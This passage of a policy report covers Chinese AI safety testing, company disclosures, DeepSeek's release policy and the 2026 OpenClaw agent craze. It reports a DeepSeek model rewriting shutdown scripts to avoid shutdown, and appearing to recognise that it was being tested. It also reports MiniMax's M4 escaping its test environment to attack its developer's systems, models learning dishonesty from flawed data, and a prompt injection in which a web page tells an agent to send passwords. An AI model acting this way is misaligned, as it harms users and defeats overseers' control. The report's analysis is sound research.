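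The researchers also studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. An OpenClaw agent keeps its basic instructions in a file that it can edit. The researchers feared that agents would pick up bad habits from other agents' posts and write them into this file. They had one model, MiniMax-M2.1, rewrite its file after spending time on Moltbook. They then gave the new file to four models and tried 30 attacks on each, hiding instructions for the agent in web pages.

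The file seemed to make the models slightly safer. Successful attacks on the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 16 to 10, and those on MiniMax fell from one to none. The researchers noted that about a third of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook were about safety, so the agents may have picked up good advice there. A different forum could have had the opposite effect. The result is mildly reassuring at most, because the test used only 30 attacks and one rewritten file.

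The research also found that models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when flawed examples made up as little as 1 to 5% of their training data. Reminding agents to be safe did little to stop them learning harmful shortcuts from experience.

The laboratory's conclusions about cyberattacks are probably out of date. In late 2025 its researchers and colleagues at two other institutions published PACEbench, a test that uses several connected computers and real defences. They concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat, because none of the seven they tested could get past a working firewall. By February 2026 the laboratory had expanded the test to 32 environments. It still found that models often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their mistakes.

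Beijing has similar institutions, but they have been less prominent in this kind of testing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is best known in this field for hosting discussions, including the one in 2024 about founding a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has a benchmark for frontier risks, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Zeng lists five affiliations on the paper, so it is hard to tell which institution did the work.

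### Concordia AI and its risk monitor

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped write the Shanghai laboratory's framework, describes itself as an independent social enterprise. It runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from many developers over time. Its staff run standard tests, attack the models' safeguards and combine the results into a separate "Risk Index" for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

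*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that in 2025 the platform's highest index had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had consistently low scores even though they were among the most capable available, so the index must reflect the quality of safeguards as well as dangerous abilities.

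In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that protection against misuse was improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference that July. In August its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". This increase was much bigger than the previous year's, but some of it may come from changes in the tests, since the platform was new.

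DeepSeek then commissioned Concordia AI to test one of its models. Concordia AI published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) in late November. The two had agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.AI, Moonshot and OpenAI.

The DeepSeek model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its safety depended heavily on guardrails:

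- Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant tests to avoid being shut down. With them, it did so in 12%.
- When testers adapted their attacks to get round the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.
- Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the subject.

People who download the model may run it without guardrails, so the worse figures are the relevant ones for them. The shutdown figures may not reflect how the model behaves outside tests, because Concordia AI reports that it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, particularly on shutdown.

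Concordia AI's independence also has limits. In the same month it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. Three of the Concordia AI contributors also worked on the DeepSeek assessment, which used a Z.AI model for comparison. There is no sign that this overlap affected the scores, and China has few other organisations with the same experience. But a small group of people now advises developers, tests their models and helps write standards.

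### Where the results go

No national standard or regulation is known to cite a particular result from CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory. The most suggestive overlap between test results and policy is on cyberattacks. CAICT found in 2025 that people without expertise could get attack code from Chinese models, and TC260's 2026 framework warns that attackers with little skill can carry out complex attacks. But by then the warning could have come from many other sources.

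The institutes probably influence standards more through their staff than through their papers. Zhou Bowen and CAICT's Wei Kai help lead WG9, where they can explain their teams' findings without citing a paper. Even so, the group's first list of priorities had no separate item for frontier risks.

Neither institute is known to have delayed a release. The CAC can delay a chatbot's release, but its checks mostly concern content. An interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, mentioned in ChinAI, explains that China doesn't require regular attempts to break frontier models' safeguards and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

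Companies have begun to publish the results of outside tests anyway, though not always before launch. Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and said that the weights and system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, would follow within days. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the 81-page card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. The delay in releasing the weights at least gave Tencent time to react to a bad result. The DeepSeek assessment came even longer after launch, if the "0813" in the model's name stands for 13 August, as seems likely.

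Z.AI's GLM 5.3 comes closest to a delayed release. According to Thorbecke, the company carried out security reviews before releasing the weights in stages. It seems to have done the reviews itself, and neither CAICT nor the Shanghai laboratory is reported to have been involved.

If a model crossed one of the laboratory's red lines, the laboratory could only recommend that its developer stop. Zhou Hui, who led the Model AI Law, has proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or release of particular high-risk systems, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. He would add it after China passes a comprehensive AI law, and he acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars don't agree on whether the country needs such a law yet.

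## What AI companies do about risk and how they reach officials

China has no law like the one Zhou Hui proposes, so a company that builds a dangerous model mostly decides for itself whether to hold it back. Chinese developers must follow the CAC's content rules, but they have made their own promises and run their own tests on catastrophic risks, and until recently they published very little about either. They also help write national standards and occasionally meet the country's top leaders, which gives them some influence over what officials will ask of them next.

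### 857 models, nine with safety results at launch

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. It reviewed 857 models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for published safety evaluation results that it could match to a specific model. The figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the count.

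| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

For the other 13 models, the companies had presumably published something about safety but no result for the model itself. In 22 of the 31 cases the result came after the launch, too late to affect the decision to release the weights, though it could still warn users.

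The count doesn't show how many models the companies tested, since they could have kept the results private. Nine results at launch is very few on any reading, but the count probably makes the companies' recent record look worse than it is. Nine companies are very unlikely to have released 857 flagship models in under six years, so much of the total must be smaller or specialised versions. Many probably also date from before developers anywhere commonly tested for catastrophic risks. A fair comparison of the 3.6% with the record of American companies would have to count their minor releases in the same way.

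SemiAnalysis stopped counting in mid-September, and several companies took significant steps over the following three months. Concordia AI's newsletter covered the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on 10 September and Moonshot's limits on using its Kimi models for cyberattacks on 29 October. The evidence for Alibaba is a brief mention in the state-owned Global Times. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) says the company has "reportedly" announced new restrictions on misuse.

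| Company | Main recent step | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Policy on when it may release weights; outside assessment of one model | The policy and the assessment, but not the decisions the company makes under the policy |
| Z.AI | Security reviews of GLM-5.3, then release of the weights in stages | When it released the weights |
| Moonshot | Limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks | Whether Kimi refuses such requests |
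| Alibaba | New restrictions on misuse | Whether its models refuse harmful requests |
| Tencent | An 81-page system card for Hy4, with independent evaluations | The results in the card |
| ByteDance | New department for alignment and preparedness | Recruitment, and any research the department publishes |

Tencent and DeepSeek have given outsiders the most to examine. The other companies may be testing just as much, but outsiders can check less of their work.

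### DeepSeek's private tests and public policy

DeepSeek seems to have tested for catastrophic risks well before it said much about them. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing it. DIGITIMES noted that the scope and timing of the tests were unknown and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek had failed.

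That same month, eight months after making its R1 model available to download, DeepSeek published some safety results for it in the journal Nature. The company found that open models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were particularly easy to "jailbreak", or get round their safeguards with a carefully designed prompt. Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models* calls this the company's first published safety evaluation.

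On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek went much further and published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risk. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes the company as saying that frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out nearly the same four, so DeepSeek may have been thinking of European regulators as well as Chinese ones.

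DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with models that already exist. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes them:

- **L1:** the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release the weights once the model has passed a safety assessment.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is behind the best models that companies offer only through their own services. DeepSeek must analyse how close it is to the red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from a new ethics committee.
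- **L3:** the model matches or beats the best models of any kind. DeepSeek may release the weights only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and it must keep a written record. The committee must approve this too.

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is better at hacking than any model people can already download but worse than the best closed models, and that knows less about dangerous biology than existing open models. DeepSeek assesses each risk separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so the model would be L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology. Before releasing the weights, the company would have to test the model without the filters on its own service, because people who download it don't get those filters. It could also approve the chatbot and hold back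 the weights, since the two need separate approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The weakness of this scheme is that a model's tier depends on what other companies have released. If a competitor publishes the weights of a better hacking model, DeepSeek's model drops from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. This is reasonable in one respect, because a criminal who can download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. But if several developers adopt the same rule, each release makes the next one easier to justify. The safety assessment for L1 models offers some protection, depending on how strict it is.

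DeepSeek will also be judging itself, since the ethics committee must have at least seven members drawn from the company's own management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

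DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, issued its release policy about a week after Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model had rewritten shutdown scripts in some tests. DeepSeek can hardly have designed the whole policy in a week, but it had commissioned the assessment and may have known the results earlier. There is better evidence that the framework Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory influenced the policy. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red lines from that framework.

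### ByteDance's new department and MiniMax's withheld abilities

ByteDance reorganised its safety work twice in 2026. In August it set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, ranking alongside its AI laboratory, Seed, and its Chinese video app, Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October the news site The Paper reported on an internal email announcing that Seed would have its own department, called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, where "preparedness" means planning for severe risks.

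Seed's department will write specifications for how models should behave, train models to follow them, test for dangers and monitor risks. It will also work on keeping agents within the limits their users authorise, and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeats The Paper's statement that no other frontier laboratory in China has a similar department. Seed also promised to work more with outside researchers and evaluators.

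TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that members of Seed's Responsible AI team and some employees who worked on chat models will move to the new department. Its head, Yan Lin, reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, which gives Yan direct access to the person in charge of building the models but not much independence. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) says that Seed is looking for ten researchers worldwide, a modest number for a company of ByteDance's size. The department is a stronger commitment than a public statement because it has staff and a budget, but it is too new to have much to show.

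MiniMax, which SemiAnalysis also included in its count, has published a more alarming account of what its own model can do. Its M4 model, released in early December, has 2.7 trillion parameters. According to Ma, MiniMax said that M4 had:

- broken published encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken;
- found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code;
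- combined several weaknesses to escape from its test environment and attack the company's own systems.

MiniMax strengthened its systems in response. It restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and said it would offer them only to a small number of approved research institutions in China. This goes further than a promise to test, because the company gave up something it could have sold. Limiting access to Chinese institutions also fits the government's concern with national security, so safety may not have been MiniMax's only motive. If people can download the public version, they may be able to recover some of the restricted abilities by training it further.

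Ma presents these steps as proof that Chinese companies are responsible, and criticises foreigners who warn about Chinese open models. The article is therefore a better source for what MiniMax announced than for how well the restrictions work.

### What companies promised in Seoul and at home

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promise to manage severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers signed, but Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, was the only Chinese frontier company to do so. Singer writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, and that their absence doesn't necessarily mean they weren't interested.

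In December 2024 CAICT announced a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, the AI Safety Commitments, which the AIIA had organised. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Z.AI and a subsidiary of ByteDance. Singer thinks the wording is similar enough to show that the drafters used the Seoul text as a model.

| | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
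| Signatories | 16 companies, one of them a Chinese frontier developer | 17 Chinese companies |
| Tests that try to make models misbehave | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about capabilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Red lines, and a plan for what to do if a model reaches them | Yes, the central promise | No |
| Measures for open-source models | No specific promise | Yes |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |

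The missing red lines are the biggest difference. A company that signed only the Chinese version agreed to look for severe dangers but not to decide beforehand which ones would make it stop. Singer suggests that red lines seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. DeepSeek's 2026 policy includes red lines, so the company has gone beyond the pledge it signed.

Both sets of promises are voluntary, and nobody outside the companies seems to check whether they keep them. CAICT would be the obvious body to check the Chinese pledge, since it announced the pledge and already tests models, but it publishes most of its test results without naming companies. SemiAnalysis came closest to an outside check, and its findings suggest that the promise of openness had little effect. Even if all 31 published results came after December 2024, that would be few for nine companies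 that release models frequently.

Researchers also disagree about what the companies agreed to. Singer sees a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. China Media Project argues that the Chinese signatories may have meant something quite different by "red-teaming", which usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. In TC260's security test for chatbots, the term mostly means checking for forbidden content. Ten of the 17 signatories had helped with the CAC's generative AI standards, which include that test.

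China Media Project's argument is a good reason not to read too much into the pledge, but a company can test for both political content and weapons. The signatories' later actions also give Singer some support. DeepSeek's policy and ByteDance's department both deal with biological weapons and models that exceed human limits, which have little to do with censorship. There is less evidence for the other signatories.

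### Why companies put content first

A Chinese company that breaks the content rules can lose business immediately. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market by refusing to accept its filing, or order app stores to stop offering an app, as happened to ByteDance's Toutiao in 2018. No Chinese authority is known to have punished a company because its model could help someone make a pathogen. Engineers who worry more about pathogens still have to get the chatbot past the content test first.

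China Media Project showed how well companies have learned this by asking three models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Z.AI recommended none and replied with general statements about how the government protects all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but also praised the government's work. One of the standard's drafters helped produce a set of sample test questions that treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity.

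China Media Project put its question to DeepSeek's model through another company's service, so DeepSeek had probably trained the answer into the model itself. When Concordia AI tested a later DeepSeek model, the protection against rewriting shutdown scripts depended heavily on guardrails outside the model. The models were different and the tests very different, but the results are what one would expect if DeepSeek had put more effort into political content.

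The courts could give companies another reason to care about severe harm. Yablonskaya describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that makes liability for generative AI software depend on fault, so a company with records of careful testing should find it easier to defend itself. However, a published test that revealed a weakness could help a victim show that the company knew about it, so the opinion encourages companies to test their software but perhaps not to publish the results.

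Experts cited by DIGITIMES say companies also keep quiet about risks because the Chinese authorities are alert to threats from AI and disclosure could damage confidence in the market. American companies, by contrast, publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money, according to Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore. If fear of a bad reaction explains the Chinese companies' silence, the disclosures of late 2026 suggest that talking about risk has become less dangerous commercially and politically. The reasons might include customers abroad, the CAC's growing interest in frontier risks, or more capable models. M4, for example, attacked its own developer's computers, which gave the developer a business reason to take the risk seriously.

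### Helping to write the rules

Companies have their most regular contact with officials in standards committees. The drafters of the generative AI security standard that CSET translated include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, Kuaishou, iFlytek and DeepSeek, as well as universities and state bodies such as CNCERT. The companies helped write the test that their own chatbots have to pass, and they had an interest in pass marks that their models could reach. The list of drafters doesn't show who proposed which pass mark.

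Large companies also employ people to study policy. The best-documented example is Tencent Research Institute, which promoted the term "deep synthesis". Alibaba has a similar institute, AliResearch. Fu Hongyu, who works on AI governance there, co-wrote the 2025 Science article on Chinese regulation. These institutes can publish reports that officials and academics will read as research, even though the rules will affect their parent companies. But the reports are public, so readers can compare them with the companies' interests.

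Employees sometimes criticise the rules openly. In November 2025 researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba discussed the strengths and gaps of China's system, and one complaint was that developers found the filing process opaque. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the call for openness to DeepSeek as a company. That probably overstates the company's role, because the report seems to be about the Science article, which Fu and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing signed with academics. Still, neither employer was likely to let its staff publish something it strongly opposed.

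Some founders have seats in the legislature or in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the legislature each March. Members of either body can send proposals to the government, and the responsible agency has to reply. In March 2025 Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi and a delegate to the legislature, called for laws against using AI to imitate people's faces and voices. Imitations of his own voice had spread widely online the previous autumn. Later that month the CAC and three other agencies issued final rules on labelling AI-made material, but the CAC had published a draft six months earlier, so Lei was supporting a policy already well under way.

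Officials also consult companies privately about rules that could hurt them. In July 2026 the commerce ministry was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, chip technology and training data. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI were among the companies consulted, according to OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. By the end of October China had new AI export controls, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight". Companies that release open models had a reason to ask for that outcome, but so did parts of the government that want Chinese models to spread abroad.

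Officials also influence companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, state entities acquired seats on some technology companies' boards during the crackdown that began in 2020. When such a company advises officials, it may partly be repeating what they have already told it.

### Liang Wenfeng's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met China's two most senior leaders within a month. On 20 January 2025 he attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people for comments on the draft Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement to the legislature. Singer sees the invitation as evidence of high-level interest in frontier AI. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, so officials must have noticed the company before that model's success.

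On 17 February Xi met the heads of leading private companies, and state television showed Liang among them. Liang was not among the six business leaders the official report named as speakers, who included Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. He may have talked to officials before or after the meeting, but the record shows only that the leadership wanted him there.

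The official account of the meeting with Li doesn't record any specific request from Liang. In a 2024 interview, he had said that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. If he asked the premier for anything, it was more likely help with computing power than rules on catastrophic risk, about which DeepSeek had said very little in public. Baidu's public objections to the draft generative AI rules in 2023 are much better evidence of what a Chinese AI company wanted from officials.

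## The official response to the OpenClaw agent in 2026

Early in 2026 OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer, became a craze in China. By the end of March MIIT, the police and state security ministries, CNCERT and TC260 had all responded with warnings or guidance. In the same weeks several cities offered money to companies that built products on OpenClaw, and China's biggest technology companies competed to get people using it.

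### How OpenClaw works and why it worried specialists

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, in November 2025. Users connect the free, open-source program to an AI model, such as Moonshot's Kimi or one from OpenAI or Anthropic, and send it requests through a messaging app. The model works out the steps and OpenClaw carries them out, for example by opening files, clearing an inbox or checking in for a flight. It remembers earlier tasks and can install "skills", add-ons written by other people.

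OpenClaw can read private data, take in material from strangers and send information out, a combination one researcher called a "lethal trifecta", according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. For example, a user might ask OpenClaw to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page might contain hidden text telling it to send the computer's passwords to a certain address. The model receives both the user's request and the hidden text as words, and may obey both. A chatbot tricked in this way might give a bad answer, but OpenClaw could send the passwords.

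The program's original settings made this worse. In its checklist *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that OpenClaw did not require a login by default. Anyone who could reach a copy over the network could therefore control it. OpenClaw also stored the keys to paid AI services as plain text.

Chinese users nicknamed the program "lobster" after its logo and called running it "raising a lobster". On 6 March Tencent held a free installation session in Shenzhen. Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* mentions hundreds of developers in the queue, while Guiyang Evening News' *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026) puts the crowd at a thousand. The crowd ranged from children to retirees. People who didn't want to queue could pay someone 500 yuan to come and install it.

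### The warnings

| Date in 2026 | Body | What it issued |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | National Vulnerability Database, run by MIIT | First official warning |
| 10 March | CNCERT, under the CAC | Alert about the default settings |
| 11 March | National Vulnerability Database | "Six dos and six don'ts" |
| 13 March | Information security centre of the Ministry of Public Security | Warning about copies exposed to the internet |
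| 17 March | Ministry of State Security (MSS) | "Safe lobster farming manual" |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China | Guidance for four groups of users |
| 31 March | TC260 | Draft practice guide |
| 8 May | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Joint guidelines on AI agents in general |

The staff of MIIT's database of reported software flaws issued their first warning about OpenClaw a month before the queue in Shenzhen. They told users to close unnecessary public access and tighten permissions, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. Three days before the warning, the security firm Wiz had announced that Moltbook, the social network for OpenClaw agents, had exposed private data on thousands of people, which may have helped prompt it. The warning doesn't seem to have slowed the craze, since Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were already renting out servers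 to run OpenClaw and the biggest crowds were still to come.

CNCERT was blunter in March, calling OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and saying that an attacker who got in could easily take full control (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). It also described the trick of hiding text on a web page. Concordia AI notes that CNCERT also warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand what its user wanted, a danger even without an attacker.

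The "six dos and six don'ts" came out the next day, as Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) confirms, and People's Daily Online published the full text. The database's staff advised people to install the latest official version, keep it off the open internet, give it as few permissions as possible and check the code of any skill before adding it. They also covered four common uses: office work, software maintenance, personal assistance and financial trading. They warned that a trading agent without an emergency cut-off might in extreme cases lose control, in the everyday sense of the phrase, and place order after order.

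The text lists agent providers and cybersecurity companies among those that helped draft the advice, which is the best evidence of companies influencing the official response. It doesn't name the companies or record what they asked for, but firms that sold agents had an obvious interest in advice on safe use rather than a general ban.

The MSS gave many of the same warnings in its manual. MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) lists device takeover, data theft, malicious plugins and excessive permissions among the dangers. Concordia AI adds that the MSS worried about agents spreading misinformation, which fits the ministry's political role. The phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's alert more than 100,000 times. Some of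 those people were probably just amused that an intelligence service was giving advice on lobsters.

CNCERT's second document was more practical. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that it had separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026) says ordinary users should install the program on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the rest of the system. The advice is sound, but people who had paid a stranger to install OpenClaw were unlikely to be able to follow it without help.

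TC260's draft guide covers the use of an agent from installation to removal, including the choice of a cloud service. Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) describes it as advice to organisations whose users install the program, and calls this problem the "shadow agent". According to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*, the guide applies to "OpenClaw class" agents, so it could remain in use after OpenClaw itself is gone.

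Other bodies issued warnings for their own fields. The central bank warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. On 1 April the patent office warned about using agents to write patent applications, Science and Technology Daily reported. A notice to industrial firms, carried by Huanqiu, warned that an agent could ignore operators' commands and damage machinery, and put the number of known flaws in OpenClaw at more than 80.

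The strictest measures were not public. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw in early March. Some notices banned certain employees from installing it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before installation, so headlines about a government ban overstated what the sources described.

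### Subsidies for raising lobsters

Local governments were moving in the other direction. Shenzhen's Longgang district published its plan the day after Tencent's installation session, and other cities followed within days.

| Place | Date | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | 7 March | Up to 2 million yuan for companies that contribute important code or build certain applications; seed funding of up to 10 million yuan |
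| Wuxi high-tech zone | 9 March | Subsidies of up to 5 million yuan |
| Hefei high-tech zone | 10 March | 15 measures, with up to 10 million yuan for eligible projects |

The figures for Longgang and Wuxi come partly from an AI-generated summary in Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026). Yicai's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* also gives the 2 million yuan figure. City News Service's *Shenzhen District Proposes Policy to Boost OpenClaw and OPC Development* (2026) describes Longgang's plan as a draft for public consultation, and the other two plans were also proposals. It isn't known how much the cities eventually paid out. Longgang also wanted to subsidise "Lobster Service Zones" offering free OpenClaw installation, and all three places hoped to attract "one-person companies", whose founders use agents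 in place of staff.

Longgang's support for OpenClaw was consistent with Beijing's broader AI policy. The national government had just published a five-year plan that promotes AI throughout the economy, as Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) notes, and the AI+ plan had already set targets for the spread of agents. According to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*, the district cited a recent central government report in support of its proposal. Within days, however, the central government issued specific warnings about OpenClaw, the most popular agent.

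Another Shenzhen district, Futian, used a "Government Lobster" in its own offices to reduce the workload of front-line staff, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The system was managed and had its own cloud security, so it didn't necessarily conflict with notices requiring approval before use.

Companies had even more to gain. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax all released versions of OpenClaw that promised one-click installation. MiniMax launched its agent, MaxClaw, in late February. Its shares rose nearly 640% in the two months after its stock market listing, making the company worth more than Baidu.

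A Fujian newspaper reported on 10 March that two prominent business figures who sat on the legislature's advisory body had praised the program. Both bodies were meeting in Beijing that month. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, liked the idea of giving everyone a personal assistant on their computer. Wang Jian, founder of Alibaba Cloud, predicted that OpenClaw would soon become cheap and widespread. Within a week or so, Zhou's company had released a "360 Security Claw" with a private encryption key left in the installation package, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026). Attackers could have used the key to intercept and alter users' communications.

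### Why the AIIA went to the cloud providers

The AIIA, the industry alliance led by CAICT, concentrated on the companies that host OpenClaw. It collected their best practices and tested the security of their services. This was probably the most efficient approach anyone took, because a cloud provider can change the default settings for all its customers at once, while a warning depends on each user reading and following it. It doesn't reach people who run OpenClaw on their own computers.

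Before the craze, in early February, the alliance led 13 Chinese companies in signing safety commitments on agents. On 10 February CAICT added agents to its safety benchmark, and its first results of the year covered agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Years of work on content security had evidently not prepared developers for software that takes actions.

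### Did anyone coordinate the response?

No agency is publicly known to have coordinated the warnings. MIIT, through its database, and CNCERT issued overlapping advice one day apart under separate names, and the two security ministries then added their own. A single body in charge would probably have published one set of instructions. The agencies could have reached similar advice without a coordinator, since they were all looking at the same flaws in the same program.

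The notices to banks and agencies are the best evidence for central direction, because so many state bodies received them within a few days. But Bloomberg's sources didn't identify who had ordered the notices, and the differences in their terms suggest that each sender had some discretion. At about the same time, on 8 March, Xinhua added a risk warning to its introduction to OpenClaw, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). The People's Daily ran a long interview on the dangers of agents the next day. Propaganda officials may have asked for both pieces, or editors may have been responding to a topic that was already widely discussed.

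In May, the CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued guidelines on agents, the first joint document from several national agencies. The guidelines divide an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official explained the background by citing phone assistants and cloud agents, the risk of unauthorised actions, and the AI+ plan's target for 2027, but not OpenClaw. The OpenClaw craze may have sped up the guidelines, but the three agencies had other reasons to write them.

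Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* sums up the official approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think catastrophic scenarios about agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", and that people can refuse to grant them. The OpenClaw craze casts some doubt on that argument, because many people gave an agent sweeping permissions within weeks of hearing about it.

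### Whether the warnings changed use

By September the craze was over. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, reports that the United States by then had more copies of the program running than China. He attributes the decline largely to the difficulty of using OpenClaw and the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it may call the model at every step.

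People began removing the program soon after the March warnings. On 11 March, a day after CNCERT's alert, the Guiyang paper ran a headline about people paying 199 yuan to uninstall the program after paying 500 yuan to have it installed. The alert may have frightened some of them, but others had had bad experiences with it. In April, a column in Taipei Times (2026) described installers who now made their money from removing OpenClaw and recovering files that users had accidentally lost.

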